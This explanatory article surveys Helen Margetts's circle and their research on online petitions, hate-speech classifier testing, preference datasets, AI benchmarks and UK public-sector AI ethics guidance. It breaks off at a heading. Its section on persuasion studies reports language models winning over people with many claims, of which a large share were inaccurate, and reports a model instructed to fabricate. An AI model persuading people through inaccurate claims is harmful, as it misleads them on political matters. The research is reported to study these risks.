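# Helen Margetts's influence through her Oxford and Turing colleagues and students

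## Margetts, the Oxford Internet Institute and the study of online petitions, 2004–2018

Helen Margetts is a British political scientist who studies how digital technology affects government and politics. After a mathematics degree at Bristol, she worked as a programmer and systems analyst at Rank Xerox. In 1989 she returned to university at the London School of Economics (LSE), where she completed a doctorate in 1996 on computerisation in British and American central government. She lectured at Birkbeck College from 1994 to 1999 and was then a professor of political science at University College London. In October 2004 she joined the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a University of Oxford department set up in 2001 to study the internet and society. She directed it from October 2011 to April 2018, according to the OII's *Professor Helen Margetts* page.

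Her best-known idea from before the petition work is digital era governance, which she developed with Patrick Dunleavy of the LSE. They argued against "new public management", the doctrine of the 1980s and 1990s that government works best when it splits services among agencies and contractors and makes them compete. In 2006 they wrote that this doctrine was finished. They argued that digital systems had become central to how government organises itself and how well it works, so states should bring the divided services back together, arrange them around what citizens need, and treat the website as the service itself.

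In May 2018 Margetts founded the Public Policy Programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's launch notice, *OII's Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme* (2018), the programme would work with policy-makers on public services and on the ethics of using data in policy. The Turing was already working with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, on how to explain AI systems' decisions. Margetts ran the programme with Cosmina Dorobantu until 2025.

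Six colleagues matter most to what came of all this, and their ties to her differ.

| Colleague | Tie to Margetts |
|---|---|
| Taha Yasseri | Colleague at the OII; co-author on petitions from 2013 |
| Scott Hale | Master's and doctoral student at the OII, then on its staff; co-author on petitions |
| Jonathan Bright | Colleague at the OII; later on the staff of the Turing programme |
| Cosmina Dorobantu | Co-director of the Turing programme |
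| Bertie Vidgen | Doctoral student at the OII; later a researcher at the Turing |
| David Leslie | On the staff of the Turing programme, where he led work on ethics |

Hale was probably not Margetts's student. He arrived for a master's degree in October 2009 and stayed for a doctorate while working as a research assistant in the department. Oxford's record of his thesis, *Global connectivity, information diffusion, and the role of multilingual users* (2014), lists two supervisors from the OII. A library catalogue files the same thesis under Hale, Meyer and González-Bailón (2016), which suggests that Meyer and González-Bailón were the supervisors. Margetts appears in neither entry. The thesis was also on a fairly different subject from hers, how far multilingual users carry information across Wikipedia and Twitter.

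### Petitions as data

Online collective action means many people acting for a shared aim over the internet, often through acts as small as signing a petition. It attracts researchers because it leaves a record. A government website lists every petition, including those signed only by their creator, while failed paper petitions usually left no trace. From February 2009, the Oxford group used an automatic script to copy the signature counts on the British government's petition site.

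That first site belonged to 10 Downing Street, which opened it in 2006, promised an official reply to any petition with 500 signatures, and closed it in March 2011. Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013), in *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street Website*, followed 8,326 petitions day by day over the site's last two years. Only 534, about 6 per cent, reached 500 signatures. The median time to do so was two days. Of the 534, 230 reached 500 on the day they opened, and just five needed more than four months.

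The three were looking for a pattern that Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two American political scientists, had described in policy attention, which they argued stays stable for long periods and then shifts abruptly. If petitions behave the same way, their daily growth should usually be close to zero, with a few enormous jumps, a distribution that statisticians call leptokurtic. The growth did follow this pattern, to an extreme degree. Its kurtosis, the usual measure of this shape, was 1,445, compared with 3 or 0 for a bell curve, depending on the convention.

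Hale and colleagues also examined which factors were associated with a large final total. The day of the week made no difference. Petitions on health and the environment did somewhat better than average, and petitions about government itself did worse. The researchers estimated that an extra thousand signatures on the first day were associated with a final total about 50% higher. This finding is limited because first-day signatures are part of the total, and the regression cannot separate the effect of a good start from the effect of whatever caused it. A petition backed by a campaign group or a big news story, for example, would do well on both day one and day ten.

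The replacement site, which the Coalition government opened in August 2011, set a much higher signature threshold, and this time the script ran every hour. In *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013) counted 7.3 million signatures on 19,789 petitions over 18 months and found that half the petitions had only one signature.

| Signatures reached | Share of petitions |
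|---|---|
| 500 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 (official reply) | 0.7% |
| 100,000 (possible debate in Parliament) | 0.1% |

Petitions with 100,000 signatures after three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours. According to the paper's note on contributions, Margetts designed the research project, Hale collected the data, and Yasseri, who trained as a physicist, did the analysis and modelling.

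### The growth model

Yasseri adapted the model from work by Fang Wu and Bernardo Huberman on Digg, a site where users voted on news stories. It starts from contagion. Everyone who signs brings in others, so the larger the total already is, the more signatures the next hour adds. Left alone, a petition like that would grow exponentially. Two numbers control the pace. One, written μ, belongs to the individual petition and stands for its appeal. The other, written r, is the "outreach factor". It belongs to the website as a whole, and it shrinks as a petition ages. In symbols:

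N(t+1) = N(t) × (1 + μ × r(t))

Here N(t) is the number of signatures t hours after launch. The number of new signatures in any hour is the existing total multiplied by the petition's appeal and by the outreach factor for that hour.

In an example of the decay with invented numbers, two petitions each begin with 200 signatures. Petition A has an appeal of 2 and petition B an appeal of 1, and the outreach factor falls from 1 to 0.1 in four hours.

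| Hour | Outreach factor | A: new signatures | A: total | B: new signatures | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 400 | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 600 | 1,200 | 200 | 600 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 600 | 1,800 | 150 | 750 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 360 | 2,160 | 75 | 825 |

Twice the appeal has produced more than two and a half times the signatures, because each hour's gain increases the next. Suppose the outreach factor then drops to 0.001 solely because the petitions have aged. Petition A, with 2,160 signatures and the same appeal as before, now gains about four an hour, and Petition B gains fewer than one.

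Yasseri and colleagues measured the outreach factor in the real data by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In the model, the average log total across all petitions equals the average appeal times the sum of the outreach factors so far. Dividing the hourly rise in that average by its current level gives the outreach factor for that hour. The factor had fallen to 0.1 per cent ten hours after launch. The researchers concluded that a petition's fate is almost entirely decided after 24 hours.

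They checked the model by plotting the average of the log totals against their variance, and the points fell close to a straight line, as their equations required. But if each petition had a fixed level of appeal, the variance should grow with the square of the summed outreach factors, so the straight line does not quite confirm the model as they describe it. A more practical limit is that the average covers all petitions, half of which were signed only by their creator, so it describes the typical petition, which fails, better than the one in a thousand that reaches Parliament.

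Later evidence from Twitter also complicates the 24-hour finding. In *Tweeting for the Cause*, Cihon, Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2021) gathered over a million tweets linking to petitions on the same site. The tweets came in two waves, one around the launch and one much later, and the four interpreted the second as a push towards the 100,000 mark. Early growth may be close to necessary for a big petition, but later activity could still matter.

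The speed of growth was hard to reconcile with a standard theory. Thomas Schelling and Mark Granovetter had each proposed in 1978 that people differ in how many others must join before they will. A few people join first and their example prompts the next group to join, so participation follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Yasseri and colleagues found no slow initial phase, even hour by hour. Their explanation is that signing takes so little effort that many people will do it without encouragement. The difficulty is reaching them in time. About half of the site's users arrived from Facebook or Twitter, where links soon disappear from view.

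### Trending petitions and first movers

If petitions lack attention, then what the website shows people ought to matter. Margetts and her co-authors use the term "social information" for what a person sees about what others are doing, such as a count of signatures. In March 2012 the government changed the site's homepage to list the six petitions with the most signatures in the past hour, which let the researchers test the effect of this information.

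*How digital design shapes political participation* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2018) compared signing before and after the list was introduced. (Peter John, a political scientist then at King's College London, had worked with Margetts on social information for years.) The officials who built the site expected the list to bring in more signatures without changing which petitions people signed. Daily signatures did not rise, whichever dates the researchers chose for the comparison, but popular petitions gained signatures at the expense of the rest. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every petition gets the same number of signatures and approaches 1 when a single petition gets them all, rose from 0.85 to 0.92.

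To explain who was following the list, Hale and colleagues point to "aimless petitioners", people who come to the site wanting to sign something but have not decided what. Only 3.5 per cent of visits began at the homepage. Most of those visitors came from Google or typed in the address, whereas most visitors to the site as a whole followed a link to a particular petition. Others signed one petition and then went to the homepage.

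The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Using later traffic figures, the researchers estimated that 40 per cent of active visits passed through the homepage. If all of those visitors signed only top petitions, the Gini coefficient could rise by about (1 − 0.85) × 0.40, or 0.06. The observed rise was 0.07. The researchers took the near match to mean that almost everyone who saw the list signed petitions from it. But because the rise exceeded the estimated maximum, it could equally mean that something else was concentrating signatures at the same time. The site was also changing, with fewer new petitions as its novelty wore off. *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2014), a conference version of the study, measured the same change over shorter windows and found a smaller rise, from 0.82 to 0.85.

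Comparing positions within the list gives better evidence, because the comparison does not depend on what else was happening to the site that spring. A petition in first place gained between 3.8 and 11.3 more signatures an hour, relative to its own recent average, than the petition in second place. The comparison also suggests that the benefit faded within a few places of the top.

Petition data don't show the signers' temperament, so the group used a laboratory experiment to study who goes first. In *Leadership without Leaders*, Margetts, John and colleagues (2013) had 186 people play a series of short games in groups of seven to ten. In each round, every player had ten tokens and read about a local public good. If the group gave 60 per cent of its tokens (48 out of 80 for a group of eight), everyone received a bonus. A player did best by giving nothing while the others gave enough. In the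 rounds relevant to who goes first, the screen showed how many people had already given, and the researchers recorded the order in which players contributed.

Just over half the players went first at least once, but few did so often. Those who did tended to be extraverts and people who believe they control their own fate, while agreeable people tended to wait. Players' timing was unrelated to how selfish or public-spirited they were on a standard questionnaire.

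Margetts and colleagues call the early movers "starters" and suggest that they do online what leaders did for older movements. The group results only partly support this. Across 217 rounds, a group was more likely to hit its target when its average extraversion was higher and when its least extraverted member was not very introverted. Having one especially extraverted member did not help significantly, although the starter theory implies that a single bold person should get a group going. The finding fits better with the idea that groups fail when too many people hang back. The participants were also strangers playing for small sums in a laboratory, and the petition data lack a slow phase, which gives reason to doubt that early signers on the real site were waiting for anyone to lead.

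### *Political Turbulence* and its reach

Margetts, John and two colleagues brought this research together in the book *Political Turbulence* (2015), which argues that social media draw people into politics through tiny acts, such as sharing, liking and signing. Most attempts to build on such acts fail, but a few set off chain reactions and become huge with little warning, making politics as a whole less stable and harder to predict. They call the result chaotic pluralism, in which interest groups form quickly around an action and dissolve again, without the membership lists and offices of a party or union. The book won the Political Studies Association's prize for the best politics book in 2017.

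Petition sites provide strong evidence that most attempts fail and a few grow very rapidly, a pattern that has now held on a third site. In *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government*, Vidgen and Yasseri (2019) studied 10,950 petitions from 2015 to 2017. Nearly two thirds had fewer than a hundred signatures, while the top ten had 30 per cent of all signatures. Vidgen's doctoral thesis at the OII was on a different subject, Islamophobia on Twitter.

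Vidgen and Yasseri tried to assess whether petitions reflect what the public cares about. They used software to sort the petitions into ten topics and compared these with the ten issues that people most often named in Ipsos MORI's monthly polls. Eight of the ten polling issues had a counterpart, though the matching was generous, with housing paired with a topic called "Local Government". Immigration had no counterpart, but this probably comes from the sorting method, since one of the ten largest petitions called for closing the borders and another for taking in more refugees. Even where the topics matched, this doesn't show that petitioners and the public held the same opinions. Internet users were younger and better educated than the population as a whole, and Vidgen and Yasseri warn against treating petitions as representative.

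The Twitter study gives some support to chaotic pluralism. Cihon and colleagues found that people who shared the same petitions formed recognisable clusters, such as football supporters and animal lovers, and that the most active were mostly ordinary users, although the single most active account was a bot. Tweets by celebrities and other verified accounts had no relation to how many people signed. But the clusters are groups only in the researchers' network diagram, and nobody showed that their members knew of one another or did anything further together.

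The weakest step is the generalization from petitions to politics at large. Signing a petition takes about as little effort as any political act, and rules that hold for it may fail for acts that take an evening or risk arrest. Hale and colleagues acknowledge in the 2018 study that failed paper petitions went unrecorded, so it is impossible to say whether signatures were less unevenly spread across petitions before the internet. Ivor Gaber, a professor of journalism who reviewed the book for *Times Higher Education*, took Jeremy Corbyn's rise to the Labour leadership as a test case. He credited packed halls, paid fees and actual votes, and thought that social media had made the change more likely without causing it. His reading of the evidence seems about right, and it is a more modest thesis than the book's title suggests.

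The petition studies offer hardly any evidence on whether signing changes policy, because they define success as passing a signature threshold. The usual example of a petition that did change policy is one from 2007 against road pricing, which drew 1.8 million signatures before the government dropped the plan. Officials told the Oxford researchers off the record that it had played a part. But the largest petition in Vidgen and Yasseri's data, with 4.15 million signatures, called for a second referendum on leaving the European Union, and none was held. Another, with 1.86 million signatures, failed to stop Donald Trump's state visit.

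More systematic work by other scholars, which Cihon and colleagues summarise, is discouraging. Scott Wright interviewed people whose petitions on the Downing Street site had received an official reply and found that many were unhappy with it, often because it repeated what the government had said before. About 300 petitions passed the threshold for a reply but got none. Catherine Bochel concluded that the site's successor rarely led to action on policy. A petition can probably sway a government that is already wavering, but the Oxford studies explain only how it gathers enough signatures to do so.

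### Where Yasseri and Hale went next

Both men have moved on from petitions but still study how people behave in large numbers online. Yasseri is now at Trinity College Dublin, where he studies societies in which people and machines interact. Hale stayed at the OII, rising from data scientist in 2015 to associate professor in 2020. The Oxford Internet Institute (2025) announced him as its next director, and in January 2026 he took up the post, which Margetts had left eight years earlier. He became a professor that August.

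His laboratory there studies how people find, judge and use information when they make important decisions, and whether speakers of less widely used languages get information of the same quality. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Scott A. Hale* page, the work increasingly involves testing generative AI systems. Since 2019 he has also worked with Meedan, a non-profit that builds tools for journalists and civic groups, where he is director of research.

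## From detecting online hate to testing language models, 2015–2026

Bertie Vidgen, who worked on petitions with Yasseri, wrote his doctoral thesis, *Tweeting Islamophobia* (2019), on hate speech among the Twitter followers of four British parties: Labour, the Conservatives, UKIP and the far-right BNP. Yasseri and Margetts supervised it. In the acknowledgments, Vidgen writes that the computational side would have been impossible without Yasseri and credits Margetts with driving the theoretical arguments. Bright was one of the assessors, and Hale gave informal advice.

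Software can only count Islamophobia once someone has defined it. Vidgen took six definitions from earlier research and tried each on real tweets. Some describe whole societies better than individual tweets. If Islamophobia means domination by a powerful group, for instance, abuse from a member of another marginalised group doesn't count. He settled on "generalised negativity against Islam or Muslims". He included "generalised" to exclude ordinary criticism of a religion and insults to one person who happens to be Muslim.

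Weak and strong Islamophobia differ on the same two dimensions, how negative a tweet is and how far it generalises. "Muslim food smells so weird" is weak, and a tweet about a Muslim invasion taking over the UK is strong. Vidgen separated them because a single category would lump together very different kinds of speech. He accepts the odd result that the headline "Muslim terrorists attack London Bridge" counts as weakly Islamophobic, since it ties Muslim identity to terrorism, even when the person tweeting it is only passing on the news.

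Vidgen trained the classifier on tweets that expert annotators had labelled. Crowd workers are cheaper but often disagree. In one earlier project, they labelled 5 per cent of tweets hateful but were unanimous about only 1.3 per cent. On tweets it had not seen, the classifier distinguished correctly between no, weak and strong Islamophobia 77.3 per cent of the time. It separated Islamophobic tweets from the rest correctly 88.3 per cent of the time, so roughly half of its errors in the three-way task probably came from confusing weak with strong.

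Even at 88 per cent, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong if what it looks for is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 tweets are Islamophobic and that the classifier is right 89 per cent of the time about both kinds. It catches about 45 of the 50, but it also flags about 105 of the 950 harmless tweets, so seven in ten of its flags are wrong. Using a classifier with that error rate to delete posts would be hard to defend. The errors matter less for comparing one week with another, as long as the rate stays steady, and Vidgen used the classifier mainly for comparisons. He found that Islamist terrorist attacks drove up Islamophobic tweeting among followers of all four parties, and that a small number of users sent most of it.

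### The footballers study

At the Turing, Vidgen led the Public Policy Programme's online safety work. Bright later took it over, and the Turing has since closed the projects. *Tracking abuse on Twitter against football players* (Vidgen, Chung and colleagues, 2022), which Hale and Margetts co-authored, was one of the team's larger studies and was done for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. It analysed more than 2.3 million tweets directed at Premier League players over the first five months of the 2021–22 season. The team built a new model to classify each tweet as abusive or not, and experts read a random sample of 3,000.

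According to AFP's *Reports say 68% of Premier League players abused on Twitter* (2022), 418 of the 618 players received at least one abusive tweet. Almost 60,000 tweets were abusive, about 2.6 per cent of the total, and 8 per cent of the abuse targeted a protected characteristic such as race or gender. The trade outlet fcbusiness reported that the experts' sample was 57 per cent positive, 27 per cent neutral, 12.5 per cent critical and 3.5 per cent abusive.

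The experts' estimate that 3.5 per cent of 3,000 tweets were abusive has a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so the model's estimate of 2.6 per cent is just below the likely range. If the sample came from the same pool of tweets, the model probably missed some abuse that the experts identified.

The share of players abused, which made the headlines, is the less reliable figure, because one tweet flagged as abusive is enough to count a player as abused. The average player received about 3,700 tweets, so a model that wrongly flagged one harmless tweet in a thousand would record nearly four false cases of abuse for that player.

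The LSE has said that the Turing's work informed the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law that makes platforms responsible for tackling illegal content and puts Ofcom in charge of enforcement. In *Tracking abuse on Twitter against football players* (2022), Ofcom explained that it commissioned the footballers study to understand online abuse as it prepared for this new role. This shows that the research reached the body that would enforce the law, when the law was already on its way, but not that it informed the Act itself. The Alan Turing Institute lists the study among the programme's impacts but does not list the Act. The LSE's statement remains unproven without more direct evidence, such as a minister or a parliamentary committee citing the research.

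### HateCheck

An overall accuracy score also doesn't show which posts a model gets wrong. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which Margetts co-authored, addressed this with functional testing, a method from software engineering. The tester checks one behaviour at a time, using inputs whose right answer is already known, instead of scoring a program on a large sample of typical material.

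To decide what to check, the researchers read earlier work and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it. The final set had 29 tests and 3,728 short sentences. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hateful speech, and the other eleven use harmless sentences that look similar. For example, one test includes "I hate immigrants" and another includes "I love immigrants". A test of negation uses sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die", which a model misclassifies if it relies on the words "Muslim" and "die" and ignores "no".

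Röttger and colleagues ran the tests on four models. Two were research models they built from BERT, an early language model, using different sets of labelled tweets. The other two were commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from the company Two Hat.

| Sentences labelled correctly (%) | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
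| All | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |
| Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| Harmless | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Negated hate (harmless) | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Hate quoted to condemn it (harmless) | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

Perspective had the best overall score but was almost always wrong about negation. SiftNinja scored 96 per cent on negation, but it did so by labelling nearly everything harmless. The overall score is also a poor guide because about 69 per cent of the sentences are hateful, so a program that called every sentence hateful would have beaten both BERT models. The first BERT model correctly classified about 35 per cent of the sentences targeting women, compared with around 70 per cent when the same sentences named any other group.

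Faults like these make a concern about free speech measurable. A platform that deleted whatever Perspective flagged would have silenced many people for objecting to hate, and others for reclaiming a slur that bigots use against them. Röttger and colleagues say the models could probably improve with more training examples of negation, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, but warn that this might introduce new biases.

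Vidgen's thesis raises a different free-speech problem, that a detector might treat legitimate criticism of Islam as prejudice. He partly addresses this by counting negativity as Islamophobic only if it is general. He also insists that calling a tweet weakly Islamophobic does not mean it should be removed, and he warns against using his arguments to justify censorship. That is a fair defence of a research tool, but a platform that adopts the tool could still use it to remove such tweets.

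Röttger and colleagues point out that passing a HateCheck test shows only the absence of one weakness. They also left out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and kept to sentences with a clear answer. At least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label for 99.4 per cent of the sentences the team wrote. A high score is therefore little guide to how a model handles cases where people disagree about what counts as hate, which are the cases where free speech is most in dispute. The English-only coverage was easier to fix. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages, although it dropped reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent.

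### Whose preferences?

Several of the same researchers then studied the disagreements that HateCheck had set aside. Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate the chatbots' answers and pushing the model towards the answers those people prefer, so the result depends on who does the rating. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much. Röttger was a co-author, Vidgen and Hale were joint last authors, and Margetts was not an author.

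They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who first described themselves and said what they wanted from an AI system. Each person then held up to six conversations, some deliberately about values or controversial subjects. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message. The participant scored each answer from 1 to 100 and continued the conversation with the highest-scoring model. This produced 8,011 conversations in which every rating links to a detailed profile of the person who gave it.

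The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans' ratings counted, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose seven places among participants from Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because even random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings. The researchers also simulated letting a small panel pick one model for everybody. Panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that suited the US population as a whole but left non-white Americans worse off. No model was the first choice of more than 45 per cent of the Americans who saw it alongside other models.

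Like HateCheck, PRISM looks beyond averages, but its method differs because it has no right answers to test against. Its sample was limited to English speakers who did paid online tasks, and it skewed white, Western and educated. The models date from 2023, so their rankings are of little use now, but the finding that the average of a representative sample can hide a dissatisfied minority doesn't depend on those rankings.

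### Safety and work benchmarks

Vidgen's later career has been in building benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models. He was first author of *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), written for MLCommons, a non-profit that runs shared tests for the AI industry. The team kept a list of this early version's flaws, which might have given people a false sense of safety, along with whatever fixes they could find. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), that list was the starting point for BenchRisk, a scheme for judging how far a benchmark can be trusted. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on the benchmark's successor, which MLCommons describes in *AILuminate* (2025).

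By 2025 Vidgen was at Mercor, a company that sells expert-made datasets, and had moved from testing whether models are safe to testing whether they are useful. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 400 cases from investment banking, management consulting, corporate law and primary care medicine. OpenAI's GPT-5 came top with 67 per cent. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) dropped the medical cases and set AI agents harder work, 480 long tasks that require finding the right files and using several applications. Google's Gemini 3 Flash led with only 24 per cent.

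Scores have risen since, though the newest ones use a different measure. The 24 per cent is the share of tasks that an agent completed perfectly at the first attempt. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* now ranks models by the average share of grading criteria they meet. An agent that meets all ten criteria on one task and seven of ten on another scores 50 per cent by the first measure and 85 per cent by the second. In September 2026, by the second measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in corporate law (67.9 per cent) and consulting (67.3 per cent), and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led in investment banking (55.7 per cent).

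It is debatable how much an employer can learn from this. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed APEX-Agents alongside two similar benchmarks. They liked its messy folders, full of duplicates and unrelated projects. But each task comes as a single self-contained instruction, with no client to question and no wider company policy to consider, and takes an expert about two hours. Mercor's staff also used language models to make the tasks harder, which may have made them less typical of real work. Brand and Burnham suspected that the awkward set of 79 tools held the models back, so the early scores may have been too low. They concluded that high scores would mean that professionals delegate more tasks, but not that whole jobs disappear.

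Vidgen and colleagues published all 480 tasks with their grading rubrics and model answers. This lets outsiders check the benchmark, but it also lets developers train on it, which could account for some of the later improvement.

### Persuasion by language models

Margetts's own research on language models has mostly been about politics and done with Kobi Hackenburg, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII). She and Hale supervised Hackenburg's doctorate, according to a University of Toronto talk notice. Hackenburg also worked part-time in the Turing's online safety team, according to the OII, and now leads research on persuasion at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

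Hackenburg and Margetts began by testing the common fear that AI would tailor propaganda to each voter. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), they had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, and some of the messages used the reader's age, politics and other details. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not significantly more so than the generic ones. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, including Hale, Bright and Margetts, then tested whether larger models are more persuasive. With 24 models and 25,982 people, they found sharply diminishing returns to model size. Larger models did better mainly because they stayed coherent and on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

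Both studies used one-off written messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied conversations on a much larger scale. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. In the first experiment, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

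| What changed | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.3 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |

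The third row describes a simple method in which the AI drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind the most. This made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so someone who wants a persuasive model doesn't need access to the largest ones.

Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, as they did with each of the successful changes, but the extra claims were less reliable. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent accurate. When they told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average set-up. About 30 per cent of the claims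 made by this most persuasive combination would be inaccurate, they estimated.

The falsehoods seem to be a side effect of saying so much. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. That test was fairly weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

The follow-up compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), again including Margetts, recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Slowing the AI to a debater's typing pace, about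 50 words every minute and a half, closed the gap and cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 a conversation to 12. The limit also removed any other advantages of long, fast replies, so the result is consistent with the explanation that AI persuades by supplying more information, but doesn't prove it.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, they found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. A more lasting concern may be that participants were poor judges of accuracy, since their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

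Hackenburg told the Falling Walls foundation, in *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, that this research is cited in the second International AI Safety Report, which is backed by more than thirty governments. The citation shows that the findings are reaching officials, though not that they have changed policy.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg returned to petitions to study action, this time without Margetts. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To count as signing, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.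 This effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Supplying facts about the issue, the best way to change opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures.

These effects are large, but the researchers paid people to have the conversations. The earlier Oxford studies suggested that most petitions fail because nobody notices them, and paying participants removes that obstacle. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main difficulty in using AI this way would be getting people to talk to it.

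## AI ethics guidance for governments, 2018–2026

As ethics lead in the Public Policy Programme, David Leslie worked on whether a government should use an AI system and what officials owe the people it misjudges. Knowing the system's error rate doesn't settle either question. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019) advised civil servants on how to run an AI project from the first idea to everyday use. The programme published the guide with two government bodies, the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service, as the UK's official guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector.

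Leslie starts from the gap in responsibility that arises when software takes over part of a caseworker's job. A caseworker who turns someone down can give reasons and face consequences for bad ones, but software can't be held responsible in this way. The people who build and use it therefore have to arrange in advance to answer for what it does.

He proposes four values for deciding whether a project is acceptable: respect people's dignity, connect with them openly, care for their wellbeing, and protect justice and the public interest. He drew them from bioethics, which focuses on individuals' welfare and free choice, and from human rights, which adds the legal entitlements that everyone shares. Because the values are too general to guide how a system is built, he adds four principles, abbreviated to FAST.

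| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Representative data, no unjustifiable variables in the model, no discriminatory results, and staff who know how to use the system without bias |
| Accountability | People who answer for each stage of the work, and records that an auditor can follow |
| Sustainability | Attention to effects on people and society, and technical safety (accuracy, reliability, security and robustness) |
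| Transparency | An explanation of each decision in everyday language, and a justification of the decision and the process behind it |

Fairness and sustainability are qualities of a good system, while accountability and transparency let other people check for them. One of the guide's firmer rules is therefore that a team should choose a more transparent model when one that judges people is too complex for anyone to confirm that it doesn't discriminate.

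Leslie turns the principles into practice through record-keeping. The project team draws up a plan of who does what at each stage, when to reassess and what to write down. Early on, it opens a "dataset factsheet" that covers where the data came from, how the team processed it and any doubts about whether it represents the population. Test results and safety self-assessments follow, and the team keeps everything in one digital process log. If someone later challenges a decision, the agency can trace how it came to build the system that way. But the log is reliable only if the team is candid, and a team can record that it discussed bias and still have reached the wrong answer.

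Between 2021 and 2023 the group expanded the guide into eight workbooks, with government funding and help from several public bodies, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024).

### Explaining a decision

Leslie was also the principal co-author of *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), which the Turing wrote with the Information Commissioner's Office, according to a conference biography, *David Leslie*. The guidance distinguishes six types of explanation. Suppose a benefits agency uses a tool that scores claims and sends the highest-scoring ones to staff for fraud checks, and a claimant asks why their payments have stopped during a check.

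| Type of explanation | What the agency would tell the claimant |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Which features of the claim raised its score |
| Responsibility | Who built and runs the tool, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | What information the tool used, and where it came from |
| Fairness | How the agency checks that the tool doesn't treat some groups worse |
| Safety and performance | How accurate the tool is, and how the agency tests it |
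| Impact | How the agency considered and monitors the tool's effects on people |

Technical research on explaining AI mostly concerns the rationale for a decision. A claimant with no income may care more about finding a person who can reverse it. The rationale is also the hardest explanation to give in full here, because a list of what raises a score would help fraudsters avoid detection. Leslie's 2019 guide lets agencies withhold details for that reason, so an honest claimant may get a vague answer. Agencies still can't treat explanation as optional because, as Leslie points out, data protection law already requires fairness, accountability and transparency where a system uses personal data.

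### HUDERIA

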